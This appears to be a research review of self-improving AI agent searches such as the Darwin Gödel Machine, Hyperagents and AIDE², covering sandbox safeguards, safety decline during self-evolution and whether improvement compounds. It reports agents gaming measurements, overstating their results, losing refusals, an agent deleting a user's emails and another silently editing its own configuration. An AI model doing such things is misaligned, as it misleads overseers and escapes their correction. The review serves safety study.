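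Some quality-diversity searches use the third option. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes FI-MAP-Elites, which keeps one archive of designs that satisfy the constraints and another of designs that do not. It takes parents from each archive in turn and places each child in the archive it qualifies for. Quality in the second archive is measured by how close a design is to satisfying the constraints. *Intentional Computational Level Design* (2019) describes a variant with both populations in every cell of a single grid. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) applies the idea to novelty search for spaceship designs and reports that moving offspring between the populations makes both more diverse.

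Unlike a spaceship that breaks a design rule, an agent that breaks a safety rule may do harm during the test that reveals the violation. All three rules in the table require running B before deciding what to do with it, so they still require a sandbox, an isolated environment where agents' actions cannot affect anything outside. Ecoffet and colleagues propose research on "selective discovery", finding good designs without ever testing catastrophic ones. They suggest, as one benchmark, a novelty search that must find as many ways to move as possible without ever testing one that hits a wall.

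Breeding from designs that break the rules also gives an imperfect check more chances to fail. Suppose the check misses one violation in 20. A single rule-breaking child has a 5% chance of passing, but if B's branch produces 20 such children and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. A search that rewards closeness to passing may make this worse by favouring designs that are hard to check.

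Letting B reproduce is therefore most useful when the violation is harmless inside the sandbox and the check is reliable. It is less useful when a language model could get from A to C in a single edit. A model might well do that here, because installing packages in a project folder is standard practice.

### Safeguards in published agent searches

The Darwin Gödel Machine's minimal criterion, the ability to edit code, keeps the search going but does not address safety, so Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in sandboxes with limited network access, strict time limits and no ability to change the host computer. They also monitored the agents' performance and code changes, recorded each agent's full ancestry and did not use the agents in real software projects. They report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour.

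*Hyperagents* used similar safeguards and also limited agents' memory and computing power. Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, and published the logs. Agents could not change the evaluator, the task data or the foundation model, and could not see the final test tasks.

Each of these measures leaves something uncovered:

- **Isolation** contains what an agent does during the search. It does not show what the same code would do elsewhere.
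- **Time limits** stop an individual run that goes on too long. They do not limit how much a lineage changes over many short runs.
- **Traceable ancestry** shows where a change came from and makes it possible to go back. Someone still has to notice that the change is harmful, and the record of ancestors omits ideas learned from another lineage, as in Liu and colleagues' Mendel Gödel Machine.
- **Fixed evaluation** prevents agents from rewriting their own tests. It does not make the tests complete, and a search has satisfied an automatic check without producing the intended behaviour.

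*Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that self-improvement could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations if benchmarks omit properties such as safety. *Hyperagents* says that hiding the test tasks does not stop agents from gaming the training tasks, and that an agent trained to predict reviewers' decisions will also learn their biases. People oversaw the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiments, but the system evaluated each change without human intervention.

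Some of the safeguards may also be temporary. *Hyperagents* keeps parent selection and evaluation fixed partly for safety, but Zhang and colleagues suggest eventually letting systems modify both, then their execution environment and even their hardware. They also say current safeguards may become strained or infeasible as systems grow more capable. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests a compromise in which one part of the system, which agents can't modify, could evaluate and halt the rest.

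### Does safety survive self-improvement?

An agent can become less safe even if nobody attacks it or changes its model. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent that writes down strategies from its past attempts and uses them on later tasks. After three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, its refusal rate for harmful code requests had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of those requests that succeeded had risen from 0.6% to 20.6%. The original agent had no stored strategies in its prompt, so part of the change may come from adding any coding advice to the prompt rather than from what the agent had learned. Either way, a search that measured only repaired bugs would not have detected this drop in safety.

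Shao and colleagues also tested tools that agents had written for themselves. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in over 76% of cases. In another experiment, the researchers gave models records of past actions and the feedback each action had received. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but went against the interests of the user or the organisation. The researchers wrote these records by hand, so the experiment shows that misleading experience can affect an agent but doesn't measure how often agents would acquire such experience themselves.

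Training can also make an agent less safe. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that a computer-using agent completed unsafe tasks 39.5% of the time before it trained itself and 55.3% afterwards. According to the survey, it is still unknown whether a system can stay safe over repeated changes without human input.

In July 2025, *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* found no benchmark that tracked safety over a long period of self-improvement. Shao and colleagues partly addressed this gap by testing one agent every ten rounds over 100 rounds of simulated customer service. A design search could track safety by running a separate safety test on every archived agent. The results would show where in the family tree safety fell, and the search could then return to an earlier agent.

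*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends checking safety when an agent adopts a change and again when the changed agent uses it. The second check matters because a stored strategy that is harmless when the agent fixes bugs could make it more likely to comply with a harmful request. The survey also recommends requiring evidence beyond a high score before a change is approved.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, develop one way to authorise changes. Their system accepts a new version only if fresh tests give strong enough evidence that it is better than the current one. They set a limit on the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement, for example 5%, and divide it among all future attempts. For attempt k, the permitted chance of error is:

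αₖ = 0.05 / (k(k + 1))

This gives 2.5% for the first attempt, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third, and the total never exceeds 5%. The guarantee holds only if the tests are valid and agents cannot alter the verifier. In a simulation of 2,000 searches for better numerical settings, a simple rule that screened each change on eight tasks accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of searches.

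Strong evidence is expensive. One of Wu and colleagues' formulas shows that about 2,030 paired tests are enough for an 80% chance of confirming a true ten-point gain on the first attempt. Each pair runs both the old and the new agent, so the tests would cost about $24,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices, more than its whole SWE-bench search. Other statistical tests may need fewer pairs. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) builds on Wu and colleagues' method and allows its system to reject every change indefinitely. It leaves open whether the guarantee holds when an agent's own changes affect how its tests behave.

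A gate of this kind rejects any version that hasn't been shown to be better, including stepping stones, the weaker designs that can lead to better ones. It would fit an archive search better as a condition for release, with weaker designs still allowed to reproduce inside the sandbox. It would also have to measure safety, since proof that an agent codes better isn't evidence that it still refuses harmful requests.

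Safety checks should compare each new agent with a fixed standard as well as with its parent. If each child may score one point lower on safety than its parent, a lineage could lose 20 points over 20 generations without failing a check. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that studied this kind of gradual decline in medical prediction models.

### Is a sandbox enough?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, argue that open-ended systems need safety measures from the start. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

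1. An open-ended system always goes on to produce things that are harder to predict than what came before.
2. People therefore cannot list its failures in advance, and a product that passes a safety test today says little about later ones.
3. The system and its environment both change, so old guidance may stop working. Small early differences can also have large effects, which makes failures hard to trace.
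4. Safety, speed and novelty cannot all be maximised, and researchers who do not choose a balance deliberately may favour speed and novelty.
5. Monitoring, constraints and safety tests must therefore develop along with the system, and must be in place before people deploy it.

The first step uses only the novelty half of the definition that Sheth and colleagues adopt from Hughes and colleagues. The other half, learnability, is a good reason for continuous monitoring, because people who keep watching get better at predicting what comes next, though perhaps not good enough to prevent harm. Sheth and colleagues add that any agent that keeps changing carries weaker forms of the same risks, so their argument also applies to searches that are not fully open-ended.

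Their examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that people use on their own accounts. One OpenClaw agent reportedly began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was part of an open-ended search, so the cases support monitoring agents in use more than special rules for research.

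A researcher who works only in a sandbox could reply that none of this applies until someone deploys the results. Zhang and colleagues are confident that their work on the Darwin Gödel Machine "was never unsafe", though they say scaled-up versions could be. Ecoffet and colleagues want researchers to study control in low-stakes systems before the problem becomes critical, which supports sandboxed experiments. Even Sheth and colleagues recommend sandboxes while other safeguards mature. They say the risks must be addressed "before further development", but also that they do not want broad limits on development and are mainly concerned about unconstrained deployment. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about when research ends and deployment begins.

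A scaffold is code, so anyone can easily copy it out of the sandbox and run it with another model. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from their SWE-bench search and replaced its model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. A design found in a sandbox can become much more capable without any further search, and safety tests done with the original model may no longer apply.

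Others doubt that anyone can constrain an open-ended system without destroying what makes it useful. Sheth and colleagues reply that finding risks early can preserve the benefits and avoid harsher rules after an accident. Hughes and colleagues add that the right safeguards may depend on how a system works, so researchers should develop the safeguards and the system together.

A sandbox is also a good place to test how controllable a search is. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while, copying it and letting the copies continue with different random choices. For an agent search, researchers could then give every final agent the same safety tests. If the results varied widely between copies, a good result from one run would be little reason to trust the next.

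## Do these systems get better at improving themselves?

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues warn that systems able to modify themselves could evolve far faster than anyone can check them. This would be most likely if improvements compound, with each one making the next larger, faster or easier to make. People would have less time to catch a dangerous change if improvements arrived sooner.

A search can keep producing better agents without compounding. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, distinguish the thing that a system changes from the "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests, selects and applies the changes. They write one round of improvement as:

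X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X is whatever the system changes, such as a scaffold, I is the improver, Φ is the feedback and k is the version number. Meta Agent Search changes X but not I, because the same meta agent writes every design. Recursive self-improvement also changes I, but improvement compounds only if the new improver is better than the old one.

### Steady, levelling off or accelerating

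In a simple model, the gain in each round depends on the agent's current ability:

gain = a + b × ability

Progress is steady if b is zero, levels off if b is negative, and accelerates if b is positive. The hypothetical searches below all start with the same ability and gain the same amount in the first round. Ability here is the time, in minutes, a skilled person would need for the hardest task the agent can do.

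| Search | a | b | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 120 |
| Levelling off | 20 | −0.5 | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 40 |
| Accelerating | 0 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 | 1,153 |

The value of b combines two opposing effects. A better agent may be better at finding improvements, but a search usually finds the easiest improvements first. Suppose each round makes the agent 10% better at finding improvements, while the next improvement becomes 20% harder to find. Each gain is then about 8% smaller than the last, even though the agent becomes a better improver every round, and the gains never add up to more than 12 times the first one. If the difficulty rose by only 5% per round, each gain would be about 5% larger than the last.

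### Why a rising score is not enough

A benchmark score counts solved tasks, so how it rises during a search depends on how hard those tasks are. Suppose each agent in the table solves every task within its ability, and a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 20 take a person up to 20 minutes, ten take 20 to 30 minutes, ten take 30 to 40 and ten take 40 to 50. The steady search then scores 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The search that is levelling off would get the same scores on a benchmark where the three groups of ten ended at 30, 35 and 37.5 minutes, and the accelerating search would get them if the groups ended at 30, 45 and 67.5 minutes.

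Noise makes it even harder to tell whether improvement is speeding up or slowing down. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% in 80 rounds. Halfway through, a steady rise would have reached 35%, growth by a constant percentage would have reached about 32%, and a curve levelling off towards 60% would have reached 40%. The standard error of a score on 60 tasks is about 6 points, so a single score at that point could not reliably distinguish these curves.

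It is more informative to test the improver directly, by giving early and late improvers the same agent to modify and the same budget.

### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* comes closest to such a test. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent rewrites its own code, but a fixed procedure decides what it should change. A hyperagent can change that procedure too. It is a single program with a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which can modify any part of the program, including itself.

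Zhang and colleagues designed it this way because being good at a task does not always make an agent good at modifying itself. Getting better at coding may well help an agent change its own code, but getting better at writing poetry may not.

The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent calls the model once and returns the output. Its meta agent receives the location of the program's code and earlier test results, and the number of rounds remaining. The system keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and chooses parents in a similar way.

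Making the meta agent editable made little difference on coding. Over five runs, Hyperagents' median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. Outside coding, the original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both paper review and robot rewards. After people rewrote its fixed procedure for those tasks, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. Hyperagents scored 0.710 and 0.372 without such help, but their lead over the customised version was not statistically significant. The editable meta agent therefore replaced some human engineering but did not clearly improve on it.

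#### Moving the meta agent to a new task

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the evolved meta agents had become better improvers in general. They measured "improvement@50", the gain that a meta agent achieves by generating 50 new task agents:

1. From each of five earlier runs on paper review and robot rewards, they took the hyperagent whose descendants had improved most, giving less credit for improvements that came many generations later.
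2. They froze its meta agent, so it could no longer improve itself.
3. The meta agent generated 50 task agents for a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It could build on the first task agent or on any of its descendants.
4. They picked the best task agent using validation problems, then subtracted the first task agent's score from its score on separate test problems.

The score was the share of grades that matched human experts' grades. Zhang and colleagues also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, each paired with the original version of the other, to find out which part of the hyperagent mattered.

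| Part taken from the earlier runs | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0–0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0–0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 |

Almost all of the benefit came from the meta agent. This is good evidence that a search can produce a better improver, and that the improver can be useful on a task that is new to it.

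The evolved meta agents used some sensible engineering practices. One wrote code to record each generation's score and compare the average of the last five with the average of the five before. Meta agents also kept a memory of what had gone wrong. In one note, a meta agent recorded that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly, while generation 64 was more balanced, and suggested combining the two. These practices are familiar, so the model may have known about them from its training data, but the search still had to build them into a working program.

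The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The first task agent scored zero at grading because it did not return its answers in the required format, not because the model could not grade mathematics. Much of the 0.620 may therefore be the score the model could achieve once a meta agent fixed the format. The original meta agent usually failed to fix it within 50 attempts, so the evolved meta agent was better, but the test exaggerates how much better it was at finding other improvements.

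#### What happened in longer runs

Zhang and colleagues then let hyperagents keep modifying both of their parts for 200 rounds on the grading task. Those that started from the earlier runs reached a median of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), and those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). Starting from the earlier runs sped up progress at first, but the difference in final scores was not statistically significant.

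Zhang and colleagues argue that improvements become harder at higher scores, so even a small difference may be meaningful. That is reasonable, but a ceiling on scores would also hide any compounding gains. In the model above, a search that levels off fits the results at least as well as one that accelerates.

A hyperagent also improved ProofAutoGrader, an existing grader that already used the correct format. After 200 rounds, the grader's test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and its accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. This shows that the system can improve a good design, but without a comparison run using the original meta agent, we can't tell how much the evolved meta agent helped.

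The researchers conclude that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. The transfer test compares only two improvers, the original and an evolved one, so it can show that the evolved one is better but not whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. To find out, researchers could save the meta agent after each of several successive runs and measure how much each one improves the same working task agent. Gains of 4, 6 and 9 points from successive meta agents would suggest acceleration, while gains of 4, 6 and 7 would suggest that the improver was levelling off.

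### Do the gains survive a change of model?

Developers replace foundation models often, so improvements to a scaffold can build up only if they also help the next model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether improvements carry over by running the Darwin Gödel Machine's starting agent and its best evolved agent with other models.

| Benchmark | Model | Starting agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
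| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

Zhang and colleagues say both sets of results suggest that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench results clearly support this, especially because the gain was larger with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the model used in the search. But on Polyglot, the evolved agent solved only about three more of the 225 tasks with either Claude model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

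One possible explanation is that the Polyglot search fixed problems specific to o3-mini. With the starting agent, o3-mini solved less than half as many tasks as either Claude model, so it may have needed help that they did not. On SWE-bench, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting agent, which suggests that the agent's simple scaffold limited both models.

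The agents also transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The best agent from the SWE-bench search scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The best agent from the Polyglot search scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, 4.5 points above the starting agent, which is about one standard error with 200 tasks.

### The limits of a frozen model and fixed rules

A scaffold can help a model use more of its ability, but only up to a limit. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts, and a scaffold makes several independent attempts and always recognises a correct answer. It succeeds 51% of the time with two attempts, 66% with three and 76% with four, so each extra attempt helps less. If the model solves a task only once in 1,000 attempts, ten attempts raise its success rate to only 1%. Better tools and instructions can raise the model's success rate per attempt, but they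 can't supply every skill it lacks.

The model that runs the agent usually also writes the changes to its scaffold, so the model's limits affect how well the agent can improve itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine. They suggest that future agents might rewrite their training code and update the model itself, which would require much more computing power.

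Fixed rules for testing and selection impose other limits. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), which describes the work on evolving evaluators, improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything that a fixed test can distinguish. A search with a fixed selection rule can still find better agents, but it can't learn from experience where to spend its effort. When agents in *Hyperagents* could rewrite their selection rule, their versions did no better than the human-designed one, so that limit may not have mattered much in a run of that length.

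Testing is also expensive, however good the improver becomes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search cost $22,000, and around $14,000 of that went to testing its roughly 41 working agents on 60 tasks, at about $350 per agent. Even if writing the changes became free, each round would cost at most about a third less. To save more, a better improver would have to need fewer attempts or make the agents cheaper to run.

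### AIDE² and its successive versions

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI apply a similar search to agents that do AI research. Their motive is that research and development tends to yield less per dollar as spending accumulates. Research agents might counteract this trend if they could keep making themselves more efficient.

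The AIDE² system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for a task, such as training a model or solving a scheduling puzzle, until it has spent a fixed amount of money. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's scaffold. The system tests each new version on data that the research agent can't see and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far. The outer agent can read about earlier versions, but it always edits the current best, so this search does not branch from weaker designs.

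The main run tried 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues call the seven improvements evidence of a sustained trend, but random variation also produces new records. If the grades of all 100 versions were drawn at random from the same distribution, the search would accept about 4.2 rewrites on average, close to the three runs' average of 4.3.

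The timing of the accepted rewrites is better evidence that the main run built on its progress. Five of the seven came at step 28 or later. If the grades were random, a single run would have that many late acceptances only about 1% of the time, and at least one of three runs would about 3% of the time. The gaps between acceptances were 2, 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, which shows no sign of acceleration.

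The gains also carried over to tasks the search had not used. Srikanth and colleagues tested the original agent, the best version at step 47 and the final version from step 85 on four other benchmarks. Both later versions beat the original on all four. The final version matched or beat a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, but the version from step 47 beat the final one on two of the benchmarks.

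The eight-day run depended on the two years of engineering it is compared with, because the human-designed agent was also the outer agent that wrote the rewrites. The run also used two models, a stronger one for the rewrites and a cheaper one for the research agents.

Some of the changes concern diversity. The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution, whereas the final agent keeps several strategies going and regularly applies a different one to the best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier attempts instead of the full history, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and lets it take more steps for the same money.

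The final agent also cheated less often than the original. Srikanth and colleagues had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then checked whether the code was still faster in a real training program. The original agent gamed the first measurement in 55% of 38 cases, and the final agent in 32%. The human-designed agent's rate was 39%, only about three more cases than the final agent.

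#### The ignition test

The outer agent stayed the same throughout the main run, so none of this shows that the evolved agents are better at improving agents. To test that, Srikanth and colleagues ran an "ignition test", in which they put the version from step 47 in the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed agent. Each outer agent ran three searches of 50 steps, starting from the same research agent.

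The searches ended with average grades of 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps and the human-designed agent after about 40, but Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. More runs would have been too expensive.

Both averages are also close to the 0.778 that the main run reached after twice as many steps. That score may be near the limit for this model and these tasks, in which case a better improver could not have scored much higher. The test leaves out the original research agent. Including it would show whether the ability to improve other agents had grown during the run, even if it did not yet exceed the human-designed agent's.

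### Improving the model itself

The limits of a frozen model would matter less if agents could invent better ways to train models. Owen and Bye tested this against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a human-designed method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their results, which is a particular problem for self-improvement because a system that relies on its own reports will keep changes that don't work.

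AI can still speed up research that people direct. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the increase, in which case progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier rate.

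This is evidence that AI already helps to produce better AI, and it doesn't depend on archives of agents. It does not show that improvements compound, because adopting one very useful tool could also double the rate once without raising it further. The evidence is also hard to interpret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

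### What optimists infer

Many AI researchers and entrepreneurs expect a "fast takeoff" as AI gets better at improving itself, according to the introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical essay. Applied to agent design search, the optimistic argument has four steps:

1. Agents can rewrite their own scaffolds and do better on new tasks.
2. Agents that do better on tasks are also better at improving agents.
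3. Their skill at improving agents grows faster than the difficulty of finding further improvements.
4. The process extends from scaffolds to the models themselves, so capabilities grow faster and faster without human direction.

The first step has good support. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents improved on Polyglot tasks that the search had not used, and AIDE² improved on four other benchmarks.

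*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) says that gains in coding ability would help with later improvements, "hopefully compounding". Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* goes further and says that better coding results mean the system "has also gotten better at improving itself". This claim has some support within coding, because the Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when the original agent wrote every change.

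An agent that gets better at its task does not always get better at improving agents. In *Hyperagents*, the customised Darwin Gödel Machine produced agents that were much better at reviewing papers, but they achieved a median improvement@50 of zero when used to improve agents for mathematics grading. Part of this failure may come from the fixed procedure used to generate their instructions on what to change. Even so, an agent's task score was a poor guide to how well it could improve agents for a different task. The evolved hyperagents did become better at improving agents, but researchers had to measure this directly.

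There is no good evidence for the third step. Neither *Hyperagents* nor the AIDE² experiments measured the improver over several generations, and progress in their longer runs looks more like levelling off than acceleration. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but that nobody has established reliably accelerating improvement.

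The fourth step goes beyond what searches over scaffolds can show. Owen and Bye's test suggests that the models they studied could not yet do this work alone, but METR's estimate suggests that AI already helps the people who do it.

### What sceptics infer

Sceptics can point out that the Darwin Gödel Machine, hyperagents and AIDE² all depend on people for the model, the tests and most of the rules. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that agents lack creativity and judgment. It says that even if better training or scaffolds fix this, progress may run into other limits, such as computing power or the need to collect data from real-world experiments.

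The data support the claim that agents now struggle with open-ended research, but not that their self-improvement will always be slow. Researchers froze the models in these experiments to save money and make comparisons easier, so the limits they observed don't show what would happen if agents could also train models. A benchmark's maximum score can make progress appear to level off even when ability is still growing. A model's failure to invent one training method is also weak evidence about what its successors could do.

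Mathematical theory does not settle the question either. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows that an agent cannot, by rewriting its own code, gain the ability to solve problems that are uncomputable with the resources available to it. But this does not rule out any problem that a computer could solve in principle, and Lu notes that the result sets no limit on how fast an agent might improve.
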